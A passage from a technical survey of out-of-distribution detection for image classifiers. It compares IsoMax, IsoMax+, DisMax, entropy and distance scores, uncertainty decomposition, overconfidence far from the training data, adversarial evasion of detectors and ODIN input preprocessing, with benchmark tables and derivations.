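$$s(x) = -\min_j \lVert \hat f(x) - \hat c_j \rVert$$

The hats mark vectors of length one. The distance scale drops out because a constant factor doesn't change the ranking. The squared distance between two such vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the score ranks inputs by the angle between their features and the nearest prototype.

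Entropy and minimum distance use different information. Adding the same amount to every distance leaves the softmax probabilities, and so the entropy, unchanged. An input far from every prototype can therefore have the same entropy as an input close to one, even though their minimum distances differ.

Macêdo and Ludermir tried both scores on both losses. The table gives the TNR averaged over house numbers, TinyImageNet and LSUN, from five runs.

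| Network | Training data | IsoMax, entropy | IsoMax, distance | IsoMax+, entropy | IsoMax+, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR10 | 84.2 | 0.9 | 89.3 | 94.6 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR100 | 46.5 | 6.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR10 | 71.6 | 0.1 | 74.8 | 82.8 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR100 | 22.1 | 1.6 | 22.3 | 43.9 |

With the same DenseNets trained on CIFAR100, scoring by entropy rejected 63.7% of unfamiliar pictures and scoring by distance rejected 80.6%. Replacing entropy with distance accounts for about half of the 34-point improvement over the original method, and the new training accounts for the other half. For the ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR100, nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing entropy.

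Distance also improved the weak result on house numbers. The CIFAR100 DenseNet rejected 29.6% of them with IsoMax and entropy, and 78.2% with IsoMax+ and distance. On the CIFAR10 DenseNet, the standard deviation on house numbers fell from 9.0 points to 0.7.

### Why distance failed on the original loss

A score that ignored the input would reject about 5% of unfamiliar pictures at this threshold. On the original IsoMax networks, minimum distance usually rejected fewer, so the familiar pictures farthest from their nearest prototype must have been farther away than almost all the unfamiliar ones. Macêdo and Ludermir's histograms also show that, with IsoMax, familiar pictures are no closer to the prototypes than unfamiliar ones are.

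This can happen because the loss depends only on differences between distances. In the earlier example, ten prototypes are each 1 apart and the scale is 10. A picture whose features lie on its own prototype has a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.0004. If its features move a distance of 1 past the prototype, directly away from the other nine, they are 1.87 from each of the others, so the gap is still 0.87 and the loss is only 0.0015. However far the features go in that direction, the gap never drops below about 0.75, so training does little to pull them back.

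Unfamiliar pictures can also end up too close to the prototypes. Their feature vectors tend to be short, as Ding and colleagues found for other losses. The original prototypes start at the origin, and weight decay pulls them back towards it, so short features may lie fairly near every prototype. That would explain the scores below chance, though no experiment has tested it directly.

Normalization removes both problems because features can no longer overshoot or shrink. With ten evenly spread prototypes and a distance scale of 1, moving features a distance of 1 from their own prototype, in a direction unrelated to any of the ten, reduces the gap from 1.49 to 0.45 and raises the loss from almost nothing to 0.09. This increase in loss pushes training to keep familiar pictures close to their prototypes. An unfamiliar picture whose features are at right angles to all the prototypes is 1.41 away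 from each. A large learned distance scale would weaken the pressure on familiar pictures, but the histograms show them near the prototypes and unfamiliar ones farther out.

### DisMax puts entropy back

In 2022, Macêdo, with Cleber Zanchettin and Teresa Ludermir, built a further loss on IsoMax+. DisMax, short for distinction maximization, shares its name with the 2019 forerunner of IsoMax but is a different method. Its logits add the average distance to all N prototypes, D̄, to the distance for each class:

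$$L_j = -(D_j + \bar D)$$

D̄ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, and the loss is mathematically identical to that of IsoMax+. Macêdo acknowledges this but says that training still gives different results because computer arithmetic has finite precision.

The average distance matters in the new score, which adds the largest logit to the mean logit and subtracts the entropy H. Substituting the definition of the logits gives a simpler form:

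$$S = \max_j L_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j L_j - H = -(D_{\min} + 3\bar D + H)$$

The mean distance is useful because familiar pictures tend to be somewhat closer to all the prototypes, including those of other classes.

The composite score includes entropy again, but entropy may contribute little to it. If ten prototypes are evenly spread and the distance scale is 1, a familiar image on its own prototype and an unfamiliar one at right angles to all ten have composite scores that differ by 1.83. The minimum distance contributes 1.41 of that difference, the mean distance 0.22 and entropy 0.20. With 100 classes, entropy contributes only 0.03. A larger distance scale would increase its contribution.

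For networks trained on CIFAR100, the composite score beat minimum distance in all 18 comparisons on TinyImageNet, LSUN and house numbers, by 0.9 to 15.2 points of TNR. Macêdo added the mean distance and the entropy at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of entropy alone.

DisMax can optionally train on mosaics. Half of each batch then consists of pictures assembled from patches of four training images, and the network learns to give a quarter of the probability to the class of each patch. This raised CIFAR100 accuracy by two to three points over ordinary training, but its effect on detection depended heavily on the unfamiliar data. For the DenseNet, the TNR rose from 86.6% to 99.0% on TinyImageNet but fell from 92.9% to 66.6% on house numbers, and the two larger networks showed the same pattern.

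### Near out-of-distribution data

All of the large gains so far are on pictures that differ clearly from the training data, or on resized ones. CIFAR10 pictures, which are near OOD data for a network trained on CIFAR100, are a harder test. Macêdo's results for this pair, as TNR at 95% TPR, look very different:

| Network | Ordinary, maximum probability | IsoMax+, distance | DisMax, distance | DisMax, maximum probability | DisMax with mosaics, maximum probability |
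|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 17.6 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| WideResNet | 21.8 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.6 |

IsoMax+ with the distance score did slightly worse than the 2017 baseline on all three networks. On the DenseNet, the same combination rejected 67.1% of house numbers, against 19.8% for the baseline. Only the version with mosaics, scored by maximum probability, beat the baseline on every network, by about three to five points. Macêdo switched to maximum probability for near OOD data because it gave the best results, and lists the need for two scores as a limitation. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive can't choose between them. The comparison includes no result for entropy alone.

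The results are better with the datasets swapped. For networks trained on CIFAR10 and tested on CIFAR100, Macêdo reports that IsoMax+ raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure that averages over thresholds, by 4.2 to 4.8 points over the baseline, to between 90.1% and 91.8%. With CIFAR100 as the training data, IsoMax+ gained nothing on the DenseNet and lost 1.2 and 2.4 points on the other two networks. On the WideResNet with the same training data, SNGP, a 2020 method that also uses a distance-based output layer, scored 80.1%, compared with 73.0% for IsoMax+ and 76.0% for DisMax with mosaics. SNGP runs at about three quarters of the speed of an ordinary network.

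### Larger images

The composite score also detected both near and far out-of-distribution data better than the maximum probability did on TinyImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR's. The near data was ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because an ordinary ImageNet network confidently mistakes them for known classes. The table gives the AUROC in percent and the classification accuracy.

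| Network | Method | Accuracy | ImageNet-O | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 61.1 | 64.0 | 81.1 | 84.9 |
| DenseNet | IsoMax+ | 60.2 | 72.3 | 95.8 | 99.4 |
| DenseNet | DisMax | 60.5 | 78.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 65.6 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| ResNet-34 | IsoMax+ | 63.7 | 73.9 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| ResNet-34 | DisMax | 64.2 | 79.0 | 96.9 | 99.7 |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 67.0 | 68.2 | 84.1 | 90.0 |
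| WideResNet | IsoMax+ | 65.9 | 76.5 | 94.6 | 99.1 |
| WideResNet | DisMax | 65.8 | 81.1 | 98.2 | 99.9 |

The gains in detection are large, but so are some of the losses in accuracy. On both the ResNet-34 and the WideResNet, IsoMax+ and DisMax are more than one point less accurate than ordinary training, which exceeds the one-percent loss that Macêdo and Ludermir had set as the limit for calling accuracy preserved. Mosaics more than recovered the lost accuracy but worsened detection on every unfamiliar dataset.

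Macêdo also trained a ResNet-18 on the full ImageNet. DisMax raised the TNR on ImageNet-O from 1.2% to 19.1% and the AUROC from 52.4% to 75.8%, while accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.6%. ImageNet-O puts ordinary training at a disadvantage because its images were selected for fooling an ordinary network, so the gain on other near OOD data could well be smaller. One network and one OOD dataset are also thin evidence about performance at ImageNet scale, the largest in this line of work.

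### Against detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use the OpenOOD benchmark, and their results can't be ranked directly against those from older tests. Macêdo counts TinyImageNet as far OOD data for CIFAR, while the benchmark counts it as near and excludes the old resized versions. The networks also differ. On CIFAR100 against CIFAR10, the baseline has an FPR of 82.4% with Macêdo's DenseNet but 58.9% with a ResNet-18 in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026). Part of that difference is probably because the benchmark treats OOD inputs as the positive class.

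Results on house-number images can be roughly compared, because the images need no shrinking to fit a CIFAR network and the AUROC doesn't depend on the convention. Pasarkar and Dieng compared 12 post-hoc detectors, including their own Vendi Novelty Score, on ordinarily trained networks. Their score uses the collision entropy of the training features instead of the predictive distribution, and estimates how much that entropy would rise within a class if the new input were added. KPCA, another of the 12, measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct the input.

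| Method | Network | CIFAR10 → SVHN | CIFAR100 → SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum probability | ResNet-34 | 91.7 | 71.3 |
| IsoMax, entropy | ResNet-34 | 97.1 | 85.3 |
| IsoMax+, distance | ResNet-34 | 98.0 | 88.0 |
| Ordinary, maximum probability | ResNet-18 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Ordinary, GEN | ResNet-18 | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| Ordinary, KPCA | ResNet-18 | 92.8 | 89.1 |
| Ordinary, Vendi Novelty Score | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 84.5 |

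For CIFAR10, the two baselines are almost equal, and both versions of IsoMax beat the best post-hoc score from 2026. For CIFAR100, the baselines are seven points apart, so the ranking is not very informative. Retraining with IsoMax still looks competitive on this kind of far OOD data after four or five years.

Near OOD data remains hard to detect. On CIFAR100 against CIFAR10, GEN, the generalized entropy score, has the highest AUROC of the 12 post-hoc detectors at 79.4%, less than one point above the maximum probability baseline at 78.5%. KPCA, which did so well on house numbers, comes last at 71.2%. The extended logit normalization of Ding and colleagues, a training method from 2025, also failed to beat ordinary training on near OOD data for CIFAR100. The gains are larger on ImageNet. Averaged over three networks, the Vendi Novelty Score reached 86.2% on NINCO, one of the benchmark's near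 datasets, compared with 83.1% for GEN and 79.9% for the maximum probability.

Entropy-type scores can also improve without retraining the network. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) ranks the values in an input's feature vector and replaces each with the average value at that rank in the training data. Like the normalization in IsoMax+, this gives every feature vector the same length. The method raised GEN's average AUROC from 80.2% to 82.5% on CIFAR100 and from 84.6% to 85.9% on ImageNet. Neither this study nor Pasarkar and Dieng's includes a network trained with any version of IsoMax.

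Learned prototypes alone don't guarantee good detection. In *VOLTA*, a recent method related to IsoMax+, Ray and Srivastava (2026) combine them with normalized features, cross-entropy and a temperature fitted after training. On CIFAR10 their network is well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 1.0%, but its AUROC for unfamiliar data is only 80.2%. Weaker features may be part of the reason, since its accuracy is 86.4%, against about 95% for IsoMax+. Ray and Srivastava warn that testing on a single pair of datasets, such as CIFAR10 and SVHN, can give a biased estimate of real-world performance. Their warning also applies to the house-number comparison above, which is the closest thing to a common test of IsoMax and the detectors of 2026.

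## When high entropy does not mean unfamiliar, and low entropy does not mean familiar

The entropic score relies on unfamiliar inputs getting flatter predictive distributions than familiar ones. Ordinary training only teaches a network to tell its classes apart, so entropy measures doubt about which label fits. Li and colleagues argue that this differs from doubt about where the input came from, because a familiar input can be hard to label and a network can confidently mislabel an unfamiliar one. They call the resulting errors irreducible for classifiers trained only on familiar data. Some errors come instead from the benchmark, and *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes one whose unfamiliar set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

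### Familiar inputs that are hard to label

Some handwritten digits could be either a 4 or a 9. A good classifier should assign a probability of about 50% to each, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. An ordinary network gives clear digits an entropy near zero, so the ambiguous digit looks unfamiliar by its entropy score even if the training data contained hundreds like it.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when the input itself is ambiguous or noisy, so that different people would label it differently. More training data doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is high when the network has seen nothing like the input, and it falls once similar inputs are added to the training data. OOD detection needs the epistemic kind. Aleatoric uncertainty isn't defined for an input that the training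 distribution could never produce, since a picture of a shoe has no correct split of probability between the digits 4 and 9.

A single predictive distribution can't show whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. If a digit classifier outputs 50% for 4 and 50% for 9, the input may be an ambiguous digit or a letter that shares features with both.

Several networks together can separate them. Suppose two networks, trained on the same digits from different random starting points, give these probabilities for 4 and 9:

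| Input | First network | Second network | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Letter | 99%, 1% | 1%, 99% | 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The difference in the last column is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It measures how much the networks disagree. In symbols, with p̄ for the average distribution over M networks,

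$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The same equation shows why entropy from a single network can be misleading. If two inputs have the same total but the less familiar one has more mutual information, its average entropy must be lower, so at least one of the networks gives it lower entropy than the other input. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a version of this that allows the totals to differ slightly, but their proof doesn't show how common such networks are. In the table, both networks give the letter lower entropy (0.056 nats) than the ambiguous digit (0.693 nats).

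They also illustrated the effect in one dimension by training five networks on single numbers with two labels, leaving no data between −2 and 2 and mixing the labels around −4 and 4. All five networks had high entropy where the labels were mixed. In the gap, entropy was high for some networks, low for others and intermediate for the rest. Only the mutual information was high in the gap and low elsewhere.

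### The ambiguous-digit experiments

To test this on pictures, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which is half ordinary digits from MNIST, the standard digit dataset, and half ambiguous ones. A generative network made the ambiguous digits by blending pairs of digits, and an ensemble of digit classifiers gave each blend several plausible labels and helped filter out unusable blends. They trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. The table gives the AUROC in percent for entropy and for feature density, which scores an input by how common its features are in the training data.

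| Network | Entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (a small, early convolutional network) | 84.2 | 71.4 |
| VGG-16 | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 83.0 | 99.9 |

An AUROC of 84% is poor for telling clothes from digits. In 2018, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf got 97.2% when they used a network's maximum probability to separate clean digits from the same clothing pictures (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*). The 84% is the average of entropy's AUROCs on the clean and ambiguous halves of Dirty-MNIST, so if entropy also reaches 97.2% on the clean half, it reaches only about 71% on the ambiguous half.

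The problem is worse at a fixed threshold. If a classifier splits its prediction evenly between two classes on one familiar input in ten, those inputs have an entropy of 0.69 nats. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs must then set its threshold at 0.69 nats or higher, so it also accepts every unfamiliar input with entropy below that level.

Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, warn against using entropy for detection in practice. They point out that the problem doesn't show up in the usual benchmarks because the benchmarks' creators removed ambiguous images. This applies to most of the CIFAR and house-number results in earlier sections. But Dirty-MNIST is extreme in the other direction, since few real datasets are half ambiguous.

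Epistemic uncertainty should also fall as training data grows, but entropy does not always fall with it. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR10, the average entropy on test images was 0.32, 0.23 and 0.27 nats, while the mutual information of a five-network ensemble fell from 0.46 to 0.22 and then 0.05.

Entropy can also be high on familiar parts of street scenes. Semantic segmentation networks label every pixel of an image, so each pixel has its own predictive distribution. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, found that their detectors, including entropy, highlighted the boundaries between classes in every example they show. The edge of a car is familiar, but a pixel there could belong to the car or the road. Filtering out the boundaries raised performance by only about a thousandth, so boundaries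 were not the main reason for the poor overall results.

### Mutual information and feature density as replacements

Mutual information targets the right quantity but requires running several networks, and its results on curated data are disappointing. The next table compares AUROCs from Mukhoti and colleagues. The networks are Wide ResNets for CIFAR, with five per ensemble, and ResNet-50s for ImageNet, with three per ensemble.

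| Training data → unfamiliar data | Entropy, one network | Entropy, ensemble | Mutual information, ensemble | Feature density, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 → SVHN | 94.4 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR100 → SVHN | 77.4 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 51.2 | 55.5 | 59.4 |

When few familiar inputs are ambiguous, the aleatoric term does little harm to the ranking, and the ensemble's total entropy ranks inputs at least as well as its mutual information. ImageNet-O, whose pictures were chosen to fool ordinary networks, is the exception.

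The feature density score comes from fitting one Gaussian distribution to each class's features after training. An input with low density counts as unfamiliar. The method uses entropy only when the density is high, because only then does entropy show whether the input is ambiguous or clear.

Density can also fail, because a network may map unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues discourage this with the residual connections of a ResNet and with spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Without these measures, density did worse than entropy on LeNet. They also help entropy. On CIFAR100 against house numbers, they raised the Wide ResNet's entropy score from 77.4% to 85.4%, only about two points below the density score on the same network.

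Li and colleagues doubt that any such measure is enough. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR10 and used dogs as the unfamiliar data. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the model didn't need features that separate dogs from cats to learn its task. The logits are computed from the same features, so entropy can't recover the missing information.

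### Unfamiliar inputs that get confident labels

The opposite error can also happen with the dogs, because a dog with the same features as a cat gets the same low entropy. Angus and colleagues saw this in Indian street scenes, where networks trained on the Cityscapes dataset labelled an auto-rickshaw as a car, with entropy similar to that of the real cars nearby.

Inputs very different from the training data can also get confident predictions, as lookalikes do. Hein and colleagues proved this for a large family of networks whose only nonlinear steps are max pooling and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, or its leaky version, which shrinks them instead. The last layer must be the usual linear one.

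Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The proof follows an input x as one multiplies it by a growing number α:

1. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the input αx can't keep crossing from one to another. Beyond some α it stays in a single region.
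2. In that region each logit is a straight line in α.
3. For almost every x, one line is steeper than all the others. Its lead grows without limit.
4. Softmax therefore gives that class a probability that approaches one:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The entropy goes to zero at the same time. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this almost always true of trained networks.

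A network with one input number and two classes is enough to see it. Suppose class A clusters at x = 1 and class B at x = 2, and training has produced the logits

$$z_A = 3\max(0,\,2-x), \qquad z_B = 3\max(0,\,x-1)$$

At x = 1 the logits are 3 and 0, so class A gets 95% of the probability and the entropy is 0.19 nats. At x = 1.5, halfway between the clusters, the logits are equal and the entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats. At x = 4, far from all the training data, the logits are 0 and 9. Class B gets 99.99% and the entropy is 0.001 nats, so the detector ranks this input as more familiar than a typical member of either class.

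Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the logits by a fixed number only delays the effect. At T = 10, the network reaches at 31 the same entropy it previously had at 4.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR10 and 28.1 for house numbers. After they moved the images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% still got more than 95% confidence on each of the four datasets tested, so bounded pixels don't prevent the failure. These images are saturated noise, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things.

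### Other measures of uncertainty

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to ensembles and to Monte Carlo dropout. They let a single input value grow while the others stay fixed, as might happen with one measurement in a patient's record. Under a somewhat stronger condition, that no logit's weight on any input is zero in the outermost region, they proved that maximum probability, entropy, mutual information and the variance of the predictions across networks all settle at fixed values. (Their text describes entropy as largest when one class has all the probability, which is backwards, but the proofs don't depend on it.)

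The theorem rules out an uncertainty that keeps growing with distance from the data, but an ensemble may still detect distant inputs, because the fixed value its uncertainty settles at can be high. With two networks, mutual information settles at 0.69 nats if they become certain of different classes, and the ensemble may well detect the input. If they become certain of the same class, it settles at zero and the ensemble misses the input. In tests by Ulmer and Cinà on two crescent-shaped clusters of points, an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members was less uniformly confident far from the data than other methods were.

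### Whether distance-based logits escape

The IsoMax loss replaces the linear last layer, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't cover it. As shown earlier, the triangle inequality limits the differences between plain distances, so an IsoMax network can't become arbitrarily confident far from the data. How its entropy ranks distant inputs depends on the values those differences approach.

When one multiplies the input of a ReLU network by a growing number, its features normally end up moving in a straight line. Write r for their distance from the origin and u for their direction, a vector of length one. The distance to prototype c_j is then

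$$D_j = \sqrt{r^2 - 2r\,u\cdot c_j + \lVert c_j\rVert^2} \;\approx\; r - u\cdot c_j$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/r. The large term r is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. What remains is

$$D_i - D_j \;\to\; u\cdot(c_j - c_i), \qquad p_i \;\to\; \frac{e^{u\cdot c_i}}{\sum_j e^{u\cdot c_j}}$$

With squared distances, the difference between two classes contains the term 2r u·(c_j − c_i), which grows with r and brings back the overconfidence of the ordinary layer.

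The earlier example of ten prototypes, each at distance 1 from the others, shows the entropy without the scale. The maximum is 2.303 nats.

| Position of the features | Entropy, plain distances | Entropy, squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| On the right prototype | 2.229 | 2.229 |
| Infinitely far, in the direction of one prototype | 2.266 | 0 |
| Midway between two prototypes | 2.290 | 2.279 |
| Infinitely far, in a direction that favors no prototype | 2.303 | 2.303 |

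With plain distances, every far-off input has a higher entropy than a familiar one on its prototype, as it should, but the margin is thin. A familiar picture whose features overshoot the prototype by a distance of 1 already has an entropy of 2.250. The ambiguous 4 or 9 in the third row scores as less familiar than an input at infinity, so the entropic scale doesn't separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

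The correct order also depends on the prototypes being evenly spaced. Suppose nine prototypes lie 0.5 apart and the tenth is 3 away from each of them. A clear picture of one of the nine classes has an entropy of 2.21 nats, while an input infinitely far away in the direction of the tenth prototype has an entropy of only 1.31, so the detector scores the distant input as more familiar. Hein and colleagues prove that the prediction of a radial basis function network does become uniform far from the training data, because its logits are sums of bumps centered on the training points and every bump fades to zero with distance. They describe finding a neural network with the same guarantee as an open problem.

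IsoMax+ rescales all features to length one, which discards their original lengths. If the features of a far-off input happen to point towards a prototype, the input looks highly familiar by both the minimum distance score and entropy. These calculations concern extreme inputs, and how often real unfamiliar pictures behave this way has to be measured.

### Training on outliers to raise their entropy

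If training doesn't produce flat predictions on unfamiliar inputs by itself, developers can demand them. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, did this for street scenes with a loss of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_j(x')\Bigr]$$

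The first part is cross-entropy on familiar pictures x with label y. The second part uses outliers x′ and is lowest when all N classes are equally probable, which is also when entropy is highest. This second part penalizes a near-zero probability for any class much more than a direct penalty on low entropy would.

For outliers they used everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, after removing those that contained people, cars or other known classes. They took a trained network and trained it for four more passes through 2,975 street scenes, adding 297 outlier photographs to each pass. Unknown objects on the road, which came from separate datasets, then stood out much more clearly in entropy maps.

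Entropy also rose in some familiar regions, so Chan and colleagues added a second step, in which a simple statistical model uses the size, shape and uncertainty of each flagged region to discard likely false alarms. Together, the two steps cut detection errors by 52% compared with the best baseline, but slightly reduced segmentation quality.

The outliers used in training can be noise instead of photographs. Hein and colleagues filled half of every training batch with smoothed noise and penalized confident predictions on it. For a CIFAR10 network scored by maximum probability, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 85.0% to 97.8%, with no change in classification error. On CIFAR100, which is near OOD data, the AUROC fell from 85.6% to 85.0%. Training on outliers seems to improve detection mainly for inputs that resemble them, which fits the mixed results of outlier exposure on IsoMax networks.

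### Deliberate attacks

An attacker with access to the network can give an unfamiliar image low entropy. They calculate how each pixel affects the entropy, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. The altered image can look the same as the original and still pass the detector.

Hein and colleagues ran a search of this kind from noise images, looking for nearby images with the highest confidence. On the ordinary CIFAR10 network, average confidence reached 100% and the AUROC fell to 3.5%, so the network scored almost all the altered noise as more familiar than real photographs. The network trained on plain noise did no better, at 3.2%. Training on the most confident image a search found near each noise image raised the AUROC to 99.9%. Even this network became overconfident when its inputs were scaled far enough, as the theorem predicts, although the median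 scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

More common attacks alter a familiar picture to make the classifier mislabel it. *TriScore* measured how well post-hoc detectors separate the altered pictures from unaltered ones. It covered ten attacks on four ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two vision transformers. Most of the attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Of the scores tested, GEN is the closest to plain entropy. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four networks, with results on ordinary unfamiliar pictures for comparison.

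| Detector | What it uses | Ordinary unfamiliar pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRef | Features | 87.1 | 59.3 |
| GEN | Probabilities | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| ViM | Features and logits | 85.4 | 58.8 |
| *TriScore* | Three combined signals | 82.7 | 65.8 |
| Maximum probability | Probabilities | 82.3 | 59.9 |

*TriScore*'s detector combines energy, the sensitivity of the decision to small changes in the features, and the stability of the prediction when the picture is flipped or cropped. It had the highest average on attacked pictures, 65.8%, which is still weak. GEN held up better than the two feature-based detectors in the table, but its results varied widely, from 55.5% on a ResNet-50 to 70.2% on a RegNet.

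An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so whether it counts as out-of-distribution is a matter of convention. Detecting it is useful either way, because the classifier now mislabels it.

These attacks targeted only the classifier, so they were a mild test of the detector. *TriScore* was not robust to attacks built against *TriScore* itself, and many of the resulting images also evaded the energy, maximum probability and GEN scores.

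## What input preprocessing does, and how well it detects

ODIN, the detector from Liang and colleagues, alters each input slightly before scoring it, using the same kind of pixel change an attacker can use to make a classifier more confident. It does this because the change usually raises confidence more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. ODIN works on an ordinarily trained network, so unlike IsoMax it needs no retraining, but every input requires a backward pass and a second forward pass.

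### ODIN step by step

For each input x:

1. The network computes the logits in an ordinary forward pass.
2. ODIN divides them by a temperature T and applies softmax. Write S(x; T) for the largest resulting probability.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient of log S with respect to the input, which gives the effect on log S of a slight increase in each pixel value. The network's weights stay fixed.
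4. ODIN moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
5. The network processes the altered picture in a second forward pass.
6. ODIN divides the new logits by T and applies softmax again. The largest probability is the score.

The formula for the fourth step is

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

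Liang and colleagues adapted input preprocessing from a method for making adversarial examples, which moves the pixels the opposite way to lower the probability of the correct label. ODIN doesn't need the correct label, because it raises the probability of whichever class the classifier already ranks highest. It uses the altered image only for detection, so the system can still classify the original with the same accuracy.

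Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures (T) from 1 to 1,000 and 21 step sizes (ε) from 0 to 0.004. One of their examples uses T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0012. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, adjacent levels in an ordinary image file are 1/255 apart, so that step is about a third of a level, far too small to see.

At T = 1,000, the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier cat example give probabilities of 33.39%, 33.32% and 33.29%. Ranking inputs by their largest probability at this temperature is almost the same as ranking them by the top logit's average lead over the others, which is how LogitGap ranks them. This is why Liang and colleagues saw little change in detection above a temperature of about 100.

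According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), temperature scaling generally improves detection more than changing the input does. But Liang and colleagues found that with the temperature T set to 1,000, a well-chosen change to the input still improved detection by a large margin on most datasets.

With both parts, ODIN cut the FPR at 95% TPR from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR10 and tested on cropped TinyImageNet images. It helped much less on near-OOD data. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD data, the FPR fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

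### Why the step favors familiar inputs

For a small step, the change in the score is approximately

$$\log S(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \log S(x;T)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Input preprocessing shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, so the pixels' effects add up. Confidence rises more for inputs where the network's output is more sensitive to the pixels.

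Suppose there are two classes and each picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Near a familiar picture, the top class leads the other by 3x₁ − 2x₂ plus a constant. Near an unfamiliar one, the lead is x₁ − 0.5x₂ plus a constant. Both leads equal 1, so both pictures have a maximum probability of 73% at T = 1. A step of 0.1 raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by that amount in both pictures. The familiar picture's lead grows by 0.5 and the unfamiliar picture's by 0.15. Their maximum probabilities rise to 82% and 76% respectively, so the maximum probability can now separate the two pictures.

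Real steps are much smaller, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a step of 0.0012 on each can raise the lead by 3.7 times the average size of the weights.

The two pictures in the example have different weights because a ReLU network is linear only within each region of the input space. If the same weights applied everywhere, both leads would grow equally and the step couldn't change the ranking. ODIN therefore depends on the network being more sensitive around familiar pictures. Liang and colleagues found that the sum in the formula tended to be larger for CIFAR10 images than for most unfamiliar datasets, even among images with equal scores. They observed this in trained networks, and it may not hold for a new kind of input. Too large a step also makes detection worse, probably because the linear approximation no longer holds.

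### The same step on a distance score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same step to a score based on distance. After ordinary training, their detector computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around these averages. The score is

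$$M(x) = -\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

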